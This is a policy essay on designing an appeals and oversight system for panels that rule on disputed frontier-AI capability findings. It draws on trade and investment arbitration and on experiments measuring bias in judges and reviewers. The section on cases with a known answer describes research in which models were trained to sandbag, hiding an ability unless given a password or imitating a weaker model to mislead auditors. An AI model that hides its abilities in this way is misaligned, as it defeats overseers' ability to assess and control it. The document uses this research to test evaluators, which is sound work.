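Critics think the draft overcorrects. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the earlier notation, the judge would have to count *F*, the harm from a false alarm, but not *M*, the harm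 from a miss. A judge who had already found an imminent risk of mass casualties would probably not ignore the danger, but the bill could easily mention both harms.

The critics also distrust the evidence that would reach the judge. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock, quoted by Hashim, expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June House draft, would instead set standards for evaluators and license them. But Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

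The draft would also override some state laws. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to block a model first and defend its decision in court soon afterwards, because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He takes the risk of abuse seriously but thinks a formal power would be better than the improvised one the government used in June.

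A panel could reduce the disagreement between Cimino and Mowshowitz. The government could block a model at once for up to 21 days, and the order would lapse unless a judge renewed it. During that time, a panel would decide whether the model had the capability the government feared. The judge would still have to decide whether the risk was imminent, since a model may be able to help build a weapon even if nobody is trying to build one. US federal judges can already appoint neutral experts, so a panel that advised the court would not be a radical change.

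### Annulment at ICSID

The losing side will often want a ruling reviewed, and investment arbitration allows only very limited review. A party has 120 days to ask ICSID to annul an award. The chairman of ICSID's governing council appoints a committee of three, so neither party chooses a member at this stage. The committee can annul on only five grounds: that the tribunal was improperly formed, that it clearly exceeded its powers, that a member was corrupt, that it seriously departed from a fundamental rule of procedure, or that it failed to give reasons.

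By ICSID's count, committees have annulled about 5% of awards, in full or in part. The success rate among requests is higher, because many losing parties never request annulment. The 5% rate may be low because most awards are sound or because the grounds for annulment are narrow. Annulment proceedings commonly take about two years.

Two cases against Argentina show how awkward this kind of review can be. Both concerned emergency measures the government took during its 2001–2002 financial crisis. In *CMS v. Argentina*, the tribunal ordered Argentina to pay $133 million. In 2007 the annulment committee found serious legal errors in how the tribunal had treated Argentina's emergency defence, but said it had no power to correct them, so Argentina still owed the money. In *Sempra v. Argentina*, a different committee considered a similar error in 2010, decided that the tribunal had failed to apply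 the treaty's emergency clause at all, and annulled the whole $128 million award.

More than $100 million therefore depended on whether the tribunal had applied a rule badly or failed to apply it. Annulment also left the Sempra dispute undecided, because a committee can cancel an award but cannot replace it. The investor had to start again before a new tribunal.

Limiting appeals from an AI panel to questions of procedure would keep them quick and respect the technical members' expertise, but nobody could then correct the panel's misreading of a safety framework. If the panel misread "in conjunction with", for example, the developer might have to add safeguards that its framework never required, or the public might lose safeguards that the framework did require. Other developers would then copy the mistaken reading.

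### The Appellate Body and what replaced it

The WTO's Appellate Body had broader power and could uphold, change or reverse a panel's legal conclusions, but it could not change findings of fact. Three of its seven members heard each appeal, and its rules gave them at most 90 days to decide, a limit the body usually met in its early years.

The United States complained that the WTO's Appellate Body missed its deadlines, reviewed questions of fact as if they were questions of law, treated its past rulings as binding precedents and invented obligations that governments had never accepted. The United States also objected to Appellate Body members finishing cases after their terms had expired. Some other governments shared parts of this criticism, but the United States could block every new appointment by itself because WTO members make appointments by consensus. On 10 December 2019 the terms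 of two of the Appellate Body's last three members ended, and it could no longer form a group of three.

Under WTO rules, a panel report does not take effect while an appeal is pending. Governments can still appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body even though it can no longer hear cases, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore.

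In 2020 the EU, China, Canada and other members set up a temporary replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree to send appeals to three arbitrators from a pool of ten, with the same 90-day limit. The arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, in a dispute between Colombia and the EU over frozen fries, and met the deadline. Their second, in July 2025, was in a dispute between the EU and China over patents. Two awards are too few to judge the arrangement by, and it does not bind governments that stay out, including the United States.

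Two rules can keep an AI panel's appeal body from being paralysed as the Appellate Body was. First, no single government or company should be able to block an appointment, so a vacancy should pass automatically to the next qualified person drawn by lot. Second, if the appeal body cannot seat three members within five days, the original ruling should become final, so that neither a developer nor an evaluator gains anything by paralysing the appeal body.

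The rules should also address the American complaints. The appeal body should have a firm deadline, and the rules should state that its members may finish a case after their terms end. Its reading of one framework should guide later panels but not bind them, because a developer may have used the same words for a different purpose.

### Standing courts for investment

The EU has tried to replace investment arbitration with permanent courts. Its trade agreement with Canada, signed in 2016, provides for 15 judges: five from the EU, five from Canada and five from other countries. Each case would go to three judges chosen at random. A separate appeal tribunal could correct errors of law and manifest errors in assessing the facts, as well as the defects that justify annulment at ICSID. The EU's agreement with Vietnam, signed in 2019, gives its appeal tribunal 180 days to decide most cases, with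 a maximum of 270.

Neither court had heard a case by the end of 2025, because every EU country must first approve the investment parts of both agreements. Their rules are useful as templates, but they don't show that such courts decide better or faster. An AI panel that needed a treaty among several governments might be delayed in the same way, starting work only after many generations of models.

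UNCITRAL has been working on reform since 2017. Besides its code of conduct, it has drafted plans for a standing tribunal and an appeal body that governments could adopt separately. At the end of 2025 its members were still negotiating both, and disagreed on whether a permanent tribunal was needed and how an appeal body would fit with the ICSID Convention, which forbids ordinary appeals. UNCITRAL's slow progress is a good reason to write the right of appeal into an AI panel's founding rules, before anyone has won a case that an appeal could overturn.

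### Which mistakes an appeal should correct

A full rehearing on appeal may not make rulings more accurate. A panel of three independent members who are each right 80% of the time gives the correct answer 89.6% of the time. If the losing side always appeals and a second panel of the same quality decides the case afresh, the final answer is still right 89.6% of the time, because the second panel introduces as many mistakes as it corrects.

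It does better if it gives the first ruling some weight. Suppose it can reverse only by a unanimous vote. It would wrongly reverse a correct ruling in 0.7% of all cases (0.896 × 0.2³) and rightly reverse a mistaken one in 5.3% (0.104 × 0.8³). The overall accuracy would be

0.896 − 0.007 + 0.053 = 0.942,

or 94.2%. That is the same as for a single panel of five. But if both panels rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to repeat the same mistake, and a new test would help more than a new panel.

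The appeal body should, however, decide questions of law and fair procedure for itself. Interpreting a framework's wording does not depend on skill at running experiments, and a mistaken reading can affect many developers.

The appeal body should review technical findings less closely. The EU's courts set out a suitable test in a 2005 case about the Commission's refusal to allow a merger between two packaging companies. The courts check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and can support the conclusion. Under this test, the appeal body could intervene if the panel had mixed up scores with and without safeguards, or had ignored four tasks that closely resembled training examples. It could not intervene merely because it would have put the chance of a crossing at 80% instead of 90%.

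When the appeal body finds a serious technical mistake, it should send the question back with instructions and order a new test if the old one was faulty. Recalculating a score might take a day. A new test would take longer, but the laboratory could do it while the appeal body considered any legal points. The Appellate Body had no power to send cases back, so it sometimes had to leave a dispute partly unresolved when the panel had not found the necessary facts.

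Questions that mix fact and law will cause some trouble, because a developer could present a complaint about the facts as one about the law, as governments did at the WTO. If the panel has already separated what "many" means from what success on two targets implies about others, the appeal body can apply a different standard to each.

Two lawyers and a scientist could hear each appeal. They would be drawn at random from a small group who never sit on first panels. The losing side would have three days to appeal, and the appeal body would decide within 14 days of the ruling, or by day 35 of the case. The bodies described above all take much longer, but the members of this one would start with a written decision, a complete file and a short list of alleged mistakes.

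A voluntary panel would have to create this right of appeal in its own contracts. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that parties cannot ask federal courts to review an award more broadly than the federal arbitration law allows. That law permits review for little beyond corruption, bias, misconduct and arbitrators exceeding their powers. But the parties can agree to appeal to a second group of arbitrators, a procedure the American Arbitration Association has offered since 2013.

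### Reopening a case when new evidence appears

In an appeal, reviewers decide whether the panel made a mistake on the evidence it had. A ruling that was correct when issued can also be out of date a month later. ICSID allows a party to seek revision of an award if it discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the tribunal knew at the time of the award. The party must apply within 90 days of the discovery and within three years of the award. Those limits suit facts about a past event, but the relevant facts in an AI case may change after the ruling.

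Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A panel's ruling could do the same, naming the model version, the tools and safeguards around it, and the amount of elicitation in the test. If the developer then gave the model new tools or trained it further, a finding that it was below the threshold would lapse. The developer would have to retest the model, and the panel would hear a new dispute only if the evaluator contested the result.

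A finding that a model is below a threshold becomes outdated sooner than a finding that it is above, because better prompting of an unchanged model can reveal an ability but cannot remove one. A developer should still be able to reopen an adverse finding if it retrains the model to remove the ability or learns that the test was faulty. The EU's rule might make it wait six months. A dispute panel should have no waiting period, but should require evidence strong enough to change the result.

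The invented case shows how to apply that requirement. The model succeeded on 88 of 160 tasks, which gave a 90% chance that its true success rate exceeded 50%. Suppose another laboratory later uses the same method to test the same version on 100 new tasks, and the panel applies a "more likely than not" standard. If the model succeeds on 44, the combined score is 132 out of 260, the chance falls to about 60%, and the ruling stands. If it succeeds on only 38, the chance falls to about 31%, and the panel should reopen the case.

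As with repeated retests, a party could run many tests and submit only the most favorable result. A model whose true rate is exactly at the 50% threshold has about a 4% chance of scoring 41 or fewer on the 100 new tasks, which would bring the combined score below half. Over ten such tests, the chance of at least one score that low rises to about 36%. A party seeking to reopen a case should therefore register each test with the registrar before running it and hand over every result. The same rule would stop an evaluator from repeatedly testing a cleared model until it got a high score.

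The original panel should hear the request to reopen a ruling if its members are still available, because they know the case. They may be reluctant to admit a mistake, but new evidence lets them change the ruling without admitting one. If they refuse to reopen it, the losing side could appeal.

### What happens during an appeal

At ICSID, the losing party can suspend enforcement by asking for a stay when it applies for annulment. The suspension lasts until the annulment committee decides whether to continue it. In the EU's courts, by contrast, a Commission decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it. California's SB 53 is stricter for one kind of case, because a court order to stop retaliating against a whistleblower remains in force throughout the developer's appeal.

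Safeguards should also stay in force while a developer appeals. By then the panel has heard both sides and found that the threshold was probably crossed, so the case for caution is stronger than it was on day 1. If an appeal suspended the safeguards, every losing developer would have a reason to appeal. But the appeal body should be able to lift the safeguards early if the ruling has an obvious flaw, such as a calculation based on the wrong model.

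A developer that has won should normally be free to release its model while the evaluator appeals. The appeal body could order a delay if the evaluator raises a serious argument and a mistake would be hard to undo. It could weigh the two kinds of mistake as the judge did on day 1, but using the panel's published probability. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, even a low probability could justify a two-week delay.

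Someone has to bear the cost if the ruling is wrong. Suppose each day of delay costs the developer $5 million. A 14-day appeal would cost it $70 million, and if the ruling had a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected cost of an unjustified delay would be $7 million. US courts often require a private party that obtains a temporary order to post a bond, which compensates the other side if the order was wrong. A bond large enough to cover the developer's loss would stop nearly every private evaluator from bringing a claim, and a levy that raised a few million dollars a year could not cover the loss either.

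The developer would therefore have to bear most of this cost, as drug companies do when a regulator takes longer to approve a medicine. It could fairly object that it would be paying for other people's mistakes. The short deadline and the option to release the model with the safeguards in place both limit the cost. An evaluator that brought a claim in bad faith, for example by hiding results that favoured the developer, should pay the developer's legal costs and lose the right to bring claims for several years. A publicly funded regulator could reasonably pay more, since it can spread the cost across taxpayers.

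### Who may appeal

Both sides in a dispute should be able to appeal, but both may prefer to leave a bad ruling alone. A developer may like a lenient ruling, and an evaluator that depends on the developer for access may not want to contest it. In investment arbitration, outside groups can sometimes submit written arguments, but they cannot ask to have the ruling annulled. At the WTO, only the governments in the dispute could appeal, although other governments could take part in the hearing. California, New York and Illinois let members of the public report safety incidents, but only the state's attorney general can sue for a violation.

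The right to appeal should not extend to everyone. A rival developer could appeal to delay a competitor, and a campaign group could appeal every ruling that cleared a model, so the developer would face a new opponent each time it won.

A public advocate could appeal on behalf of people outside the dispute. Many US states have a similar office that represents consumers when electricity companies ask to raise their prices. The advocate would have a security clearance, read the sealed annex and receive requests from the public. It could appeal on the same grounds and within the same three days as the parties, and the appeal body would hear all appeals together. It should also be able to object if the parties settle on terms that leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

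The advocate should represent people who would benefit from a model as well as those it might harm. If a panel wrongly held back a model that hospitals used to find security flaws, and the developer decided the model was not worth an appeal, the advocate could bring one. A legislature should appoint the advocate for a single term and fund the office separately from the panel, since an advocate who relied on the panel for money might hesitate to say it was wrong.

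A watchdog group that brought the original claim should have the same right of appeal as any other party. Other groups, rival developers and independent researchers could send short written arguments, stating who paid for them. A regulator that was not a party but has to act on the ruling should be able to ask the panel to clarify it if it is ambiguous, and to appeal if the panel decided a question that the law leaves to the regulator.

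## Testing whether the panel is impartial

An appeal can correct a single ruling, but it won't show whether the panel as a whole leans towards developers or evaluators. Counting wins won't show this either, because the parties decide which disputes reach the panel. The panel could favour one side even if developers won about half their cases.

### Why an even win rate proves nothing

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that parties tend to settle clear cases and fight close ones. In their model, each side estimates how far the facts lie from the legal standard, makes some error, and works out the claimant's chance of winning. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, give the condition for a trial as

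*P*₁ − *P*₂ > (*C* − *S*) / *J*,

where *P*₁ is the claimant's estimate of that chance, *P*₂ is the defendant's, *C* and *S* are the two sides' combined costs of a trial and of a settlement, and *J* is the sum at stake. The two sides therefore go to trial only if the claimant is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant.

Such disagreements are largest in close cases. Suppose the defendant's reading of the facts is always one standard deviation less favourable to the claimant than the claimant's own. If the claimant's reading falls exactly on the legal standard, the two sides put the claimant's chance of winning at 50% and 16%. If it falls two standard deviations short, they differ little, putting the chance at 2.2% and 0.1%.

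In a capability dispute, the parties settle when the developer adds safeguards or the evaluator withdraws its finding. Suppose a framework's threshold is a 50% success rate, but a panel that favours developers requires 60% in practice. Both sides would notice after a few rulings. Evaluators would stop bringing claims about models that succeed 52% of the time, and developers would stop defending models that succeed 70% of the time. The remaining disputes would cluster around 60%, and each side would win about half of them, as it would if the panel were fair.

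The main criticism of Priest and Klein's 50% prediction is that it requires both sides to have equal stakes and to predict rulings very accurately. Most other models of litigation do not support it. Steven Shavell proved that any win rate is possible when one side knows more than the other. Priest and Klein also thought that about 99% of US cases settled, whereas Klerman and Lee put the figure at around two-thirds.

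Their more basic claim, that litigated cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up much better. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims that involved no error.

A lopsided win rate would not prove bias either. A developer usually knows its model better than the evaluator does, so it can settle the cases it expects to lose and win most of the others.

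Klerman and Lee think win rates can still be informative when researchers compare different judges or periods. A panel for AI disputes would be well suited to such comparisons because drawing members at random gives those from different backgrounds similar cases, but it would be difficult to get enough cases.

### How many rulings a comparison needs

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether panels chaired by former developer staff rule for developers more often than other panels do. The approximate number of rulings needed in each group is

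*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' true rates of ruling for developers. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists.

The overseer needs about 90 rulings in each group to detect a difference between rates of 50% and 70%, and about 385 to detect one between 50% and 60%. A panel that hears ten cases a year, split evenly between the groups, would take 18 years to detect the larger difference and 77 years to detect the smaller one. With four-year terms, the whole roster would have changed several times by then.

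An overseer can learn almost nothing about a panel's impartiality from one year's rulings. A panel equally likely to rule for either side has a 17% chance of favouring developers in at least seven of ten cases. The overseer therefore needs tests that don't depend on the panel's own caseload.

### Giving two panels the same file

One test is to give the same file to two panels and see how often they agree. Investment arbitration produced an accidental example when Ronald Lauder and a company he controlled brought separate claims against the Czech Republic over the same television station. IISD's *CME v. Czech Republic, Lauder v. Czech Republic* (2011) recounts that one tribunal rejected all of Lauder's requests for relief on 3 September 2001, and the other found for the company on every claim ten days later. The two cases fell under different treaties, but the tribunals also disagreed about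 the facts. One accepted that the Czech media regulator had been trying to enforce the law, while the other decided that the regulator had no legitimate concerns.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran this test in 2021 by sending each of 882 papers to two committees, as *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports. The committees reached different decisions on whether to accept the paper in 23% of cases. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so even a unanimous ruling can depend on who sits on the panel.

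An overseer has to compare the result with what chance would produce. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) revisits a similar experiment from 2014 and reports that two committees deciding at random would have agreed on about 64% of papers, because both would have rejected most of them. For the 2021 papers, random decisions would have produced 35% disagreement, so the actual committees did better than chance, but not by much.

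For an AI panel, the overseer could have two panels rule on the same 20 anonymised files from closed cases, with about equal numbers of past rulings each way. If each panel has three independent technical members who are each right 80% of the time, the two panels will agree on about 81% of files, so even good panels should disagree on about four of the 20. Eight or more disagreements should worry the overseer, because good panels would produce that many only about 2% of the time, while panels ruling at random would do so 87% of the time. If the panel with more former developer staff also clears the model in nearly every disagreement, the problem is probably slant and not just inconsistency.

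NeurIPS did not tell the committees about the experiment and gave the copies the ID numbers of withdrawn papers. An overseer would find it harder to keep such a test secret from panels that settle AI disputes, because their members belong to a small field and may recognise a case or discuss it with each other. The overseer should give both panels the file in the same week, leave out anyone who worked on the original case, and ask members afterwards whether they recognised it.

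### Swapping the names

In a name-swap test, panel members read files that are identical except for the names, which are assigned at random, as in Puig and Strezhnev's experiment. Only the names can then explain a clear gap in the answers.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. Each judge's case involved one of two defendants, whose differences were legally irrelevant. The share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, but the judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. An overseer who read only an AI panel's published reasons could miss this kind of bias.

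With so few judges, the true gap could be much smaller. But *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports a later experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, in which irrelevant facts about the defendant seemed to matter more than precedent did.

Authors' names also influence scientists' reviews. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, asked researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the colleague's.

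The overseer should test the roster's own members, because substitutes may behave differently. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave judges and law students the same case in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges but the law did not, while the students showed the opposite pattern. Holste and Spamann (2025) conclude in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that only fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges, are likely to reflect what happens in court.

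A roster of 30 people is large enough for a useful test. Suppose each member reads six files, three with one set of names and three with the other, and a random half of the roster sees each version of each file. That would produce 90 answers for each set of names, as many as the overseer would get from 18 years of rulings. If each file took an hour, as it did for the judges, each member would spend about a day on the test. A gap of 15 percentage points or more between the two sets of answers should worry the overseer, because a gap that large would rarely occur by chance. The test would measure individual members' bias, which discussion within a panel might reduce or increase.

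The overseer can swap the names of two developers, or those of a government institute and a small private evaluator. Swapping a developer with an evaluator requires more care. A developer that says its own model is dangerous is speaking against its interests, so members have good reason to find it more believable than an evaluator who says the same. Developer-evaluator swaps work best in disputes about a framework's wording, where it shouldn't matter who proposed a reading.

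Members might also recognise a model from its writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that identified, with 97.1% accuracy, which of five chatbots had written a text. It still worked when another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text. Members may be less accurate, but they could use an AI tool to check. The safest files for this test therefore contain tables of results and descriptions of methods, with few or no transcripts. Afterwards, the overseer should ask members to guess the real names and separately analyse the decisions of those who guess correctly.

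### Cases with a known answer

Neither of these tests can show whether a ruling was correct. For that, the overseer needs cases with a known answer.

Some test cases will come from past disputes. Suppose a developer said in March that its model could not break into hardened networks, and by August users had shown that it could. The overseer could give a panel only the evidence available in March. Members who follow the news might remember what happened, so the overseer should change identifying details and exclude anyone who recognises the case.

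A collection of past disputes would also lean toward cases where the model had the disputed ability, because it is easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A panel that called every model dangerous would therefore get a high score.

Planting the ability in a model avoids this problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, the team could prove that a model had the hidden ability. It also gave ordinary models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. To test an AI panel, a laboratory could prepare ten models with a hidden but harmless skill and ten without it. Two groups of testers would play the developer and the evaluator, and the panel would rule on their evidence.

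A panel of the quality assumed above would make about two mistakes in 20 such cases. Six or more should worry the overseer, since a good panel would make that many only about 1% of the time, while a panel that guessed would do so 98% of the time. Six mistakes that all favoured the same side would also suggest bias, because if each mistake were equally likely to favour either side, all six would favour the same one only about 3% of the time. The panel should use the "more likely than not" standard in these tests, since a more cautious standard would produce extra false alarms by design.

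Because members give probabilities, the overseer can also score each person's answers with

(*probability* − *outcome*)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the model had the ability and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, so an average above 0.25 over 20 cases would be a bad sign.

The answer key can be wrong too. The Houston Forensic Science Center puts fake evidence into its analysts' normal work to test them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which the staff who prepared a cocaine sample had contaminated it with methamphetamine. The analyst correctly reported both drugs.

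AI models can also fail to show behaviour that was planted in them, so an overseer should check how clearly a model shows it before a panel sees the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, which could help an overseer prepare cases about misalignment. For *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened models from this set for how clearly they showed their planted behaviour, and used seven of them. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than those trained on examples of the behaviour, so a set made with only one method could make a panel look better or worse than it is.

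Houston's analysts completed 901 fake cases from 2015 to 2018 and spotted 51 of them. They recognized some by handwriting too neat for a police officer's and others by fingerprints that were "too good". The laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a fake and charges $1 for a wrong guess, then uses the clues to make better fakes. A panel for AI disputes could copy this scheme, since its members might notice that a planted model was unusually weak or that nobody had heard of the dispute.

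But a panel that hears ten cases a year has few real cases among which to hide a fake. At Houston's target of 5% of casework, it would get one fake case every two years. Most tests would therefore have to be open, and people may try harder when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories made more mistakes on hidden test samples than on declared ones. The overseer should treat the results of open tests as the panel's best performance.

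### A panel can be even-handed and usually wrong

A panel can pass every test of impartiality and still be wrong 70% of the time. Suppose it gets only three of the ten models with the hidden skill right, and only three of the ten without it. It rules for the developer seven times wrongly and three times rightly, so each side wins ten rulings. The panel might also ignore the parties' names completely, and a second panel using the same methods would probably agree with it.

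Neutrality didn't protect the investigators in Taylor and colleagues' experiment from misleading evidence. They had no stake in any particular model, but at first they judged only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two models that were hiding an ability and wrongly accused all three that were not. The models with odd habits looked suspicious, while the one they missed had learned to imitate a weaker model convincingly. Even after they were allowed to train the models, they got only two right. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the other team had set out to fool the investigators, so real disputes may be easier.

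Removing a bias may not improve accuracy either. In a 2016 experiment, reviewers for an orthopaedics journal read an invented paper containing five deliberate errors. Of those who saw its prestigious authors' names, 87% recommended accepting it, compared with 68% of those who didn't, according to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016). Hiding the names made reviewers stricter but no better at finding the errors. Kanu Okike, who led the study, says in Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) that both groups found fewer than one of the five errors on average. The errors were meant to be subtle, and reviewers may have been looking for larger problems.

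The remedy depends on which test the panel fails. If names sway its members, the registrar can remove them from the files where possible. If the members are neutral but wrong, they need better tests, more training or colleagues from other fields, and stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not help.

### Records to publish from the first day

Tests cover only what the overseer thinks to test, so outsiders should be able to look for other problems. The panel can't reliably reconstruct missing records years later, so it should publish the following starting with its first case, with secret details removed.

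| Record | What to publish | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Everyone drawn for each case, their past employers, and who stepped aside and why | Whether some kinds of member rarely end up on panels |
| Challenges | Who objected to whom, the grounds and the decision | Whether one side succeeds more often with similar objections |
| Votes | Each member's probability and reasons, or vote on a question of wording | Whether a member always leans the same way |
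| Time taken | The date of every step and the cause of any delay | Whether delays tend to help one side |
| Settled and withdrawn claims | The question in dispute, how far the case had got and who gave way | How the cases that reached a ruling differ from the rest |
| Later evidence | New tests, incidents and corrections that bear on each finding | Whether the panel was right |

If the parties nominate members, the panel would have to delay publishing how each member voted, for the reasons given earlier. It also should not publish a ranking of members by how often they rule for developers, because that could push members to even out their records.

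Wrongful clearances will come to light more often than wrongful restrictions, so every year the overseer should pick some clearances and some restrictions at random and have a laboratory retest those models with the latest methods. Developers would need to keep the exact versions that the panel ruled on.

Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors' work. The same groups could fund tests of the panel, as long as none of them could choose the cases or withhold the results.

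The overseer should announce in advance what result would count as a failure. Even so, four separate tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would wrongly flag a sound panel in about 19% of years, so a failure should lead to a second test with new files before anyone loses a place on the roster.
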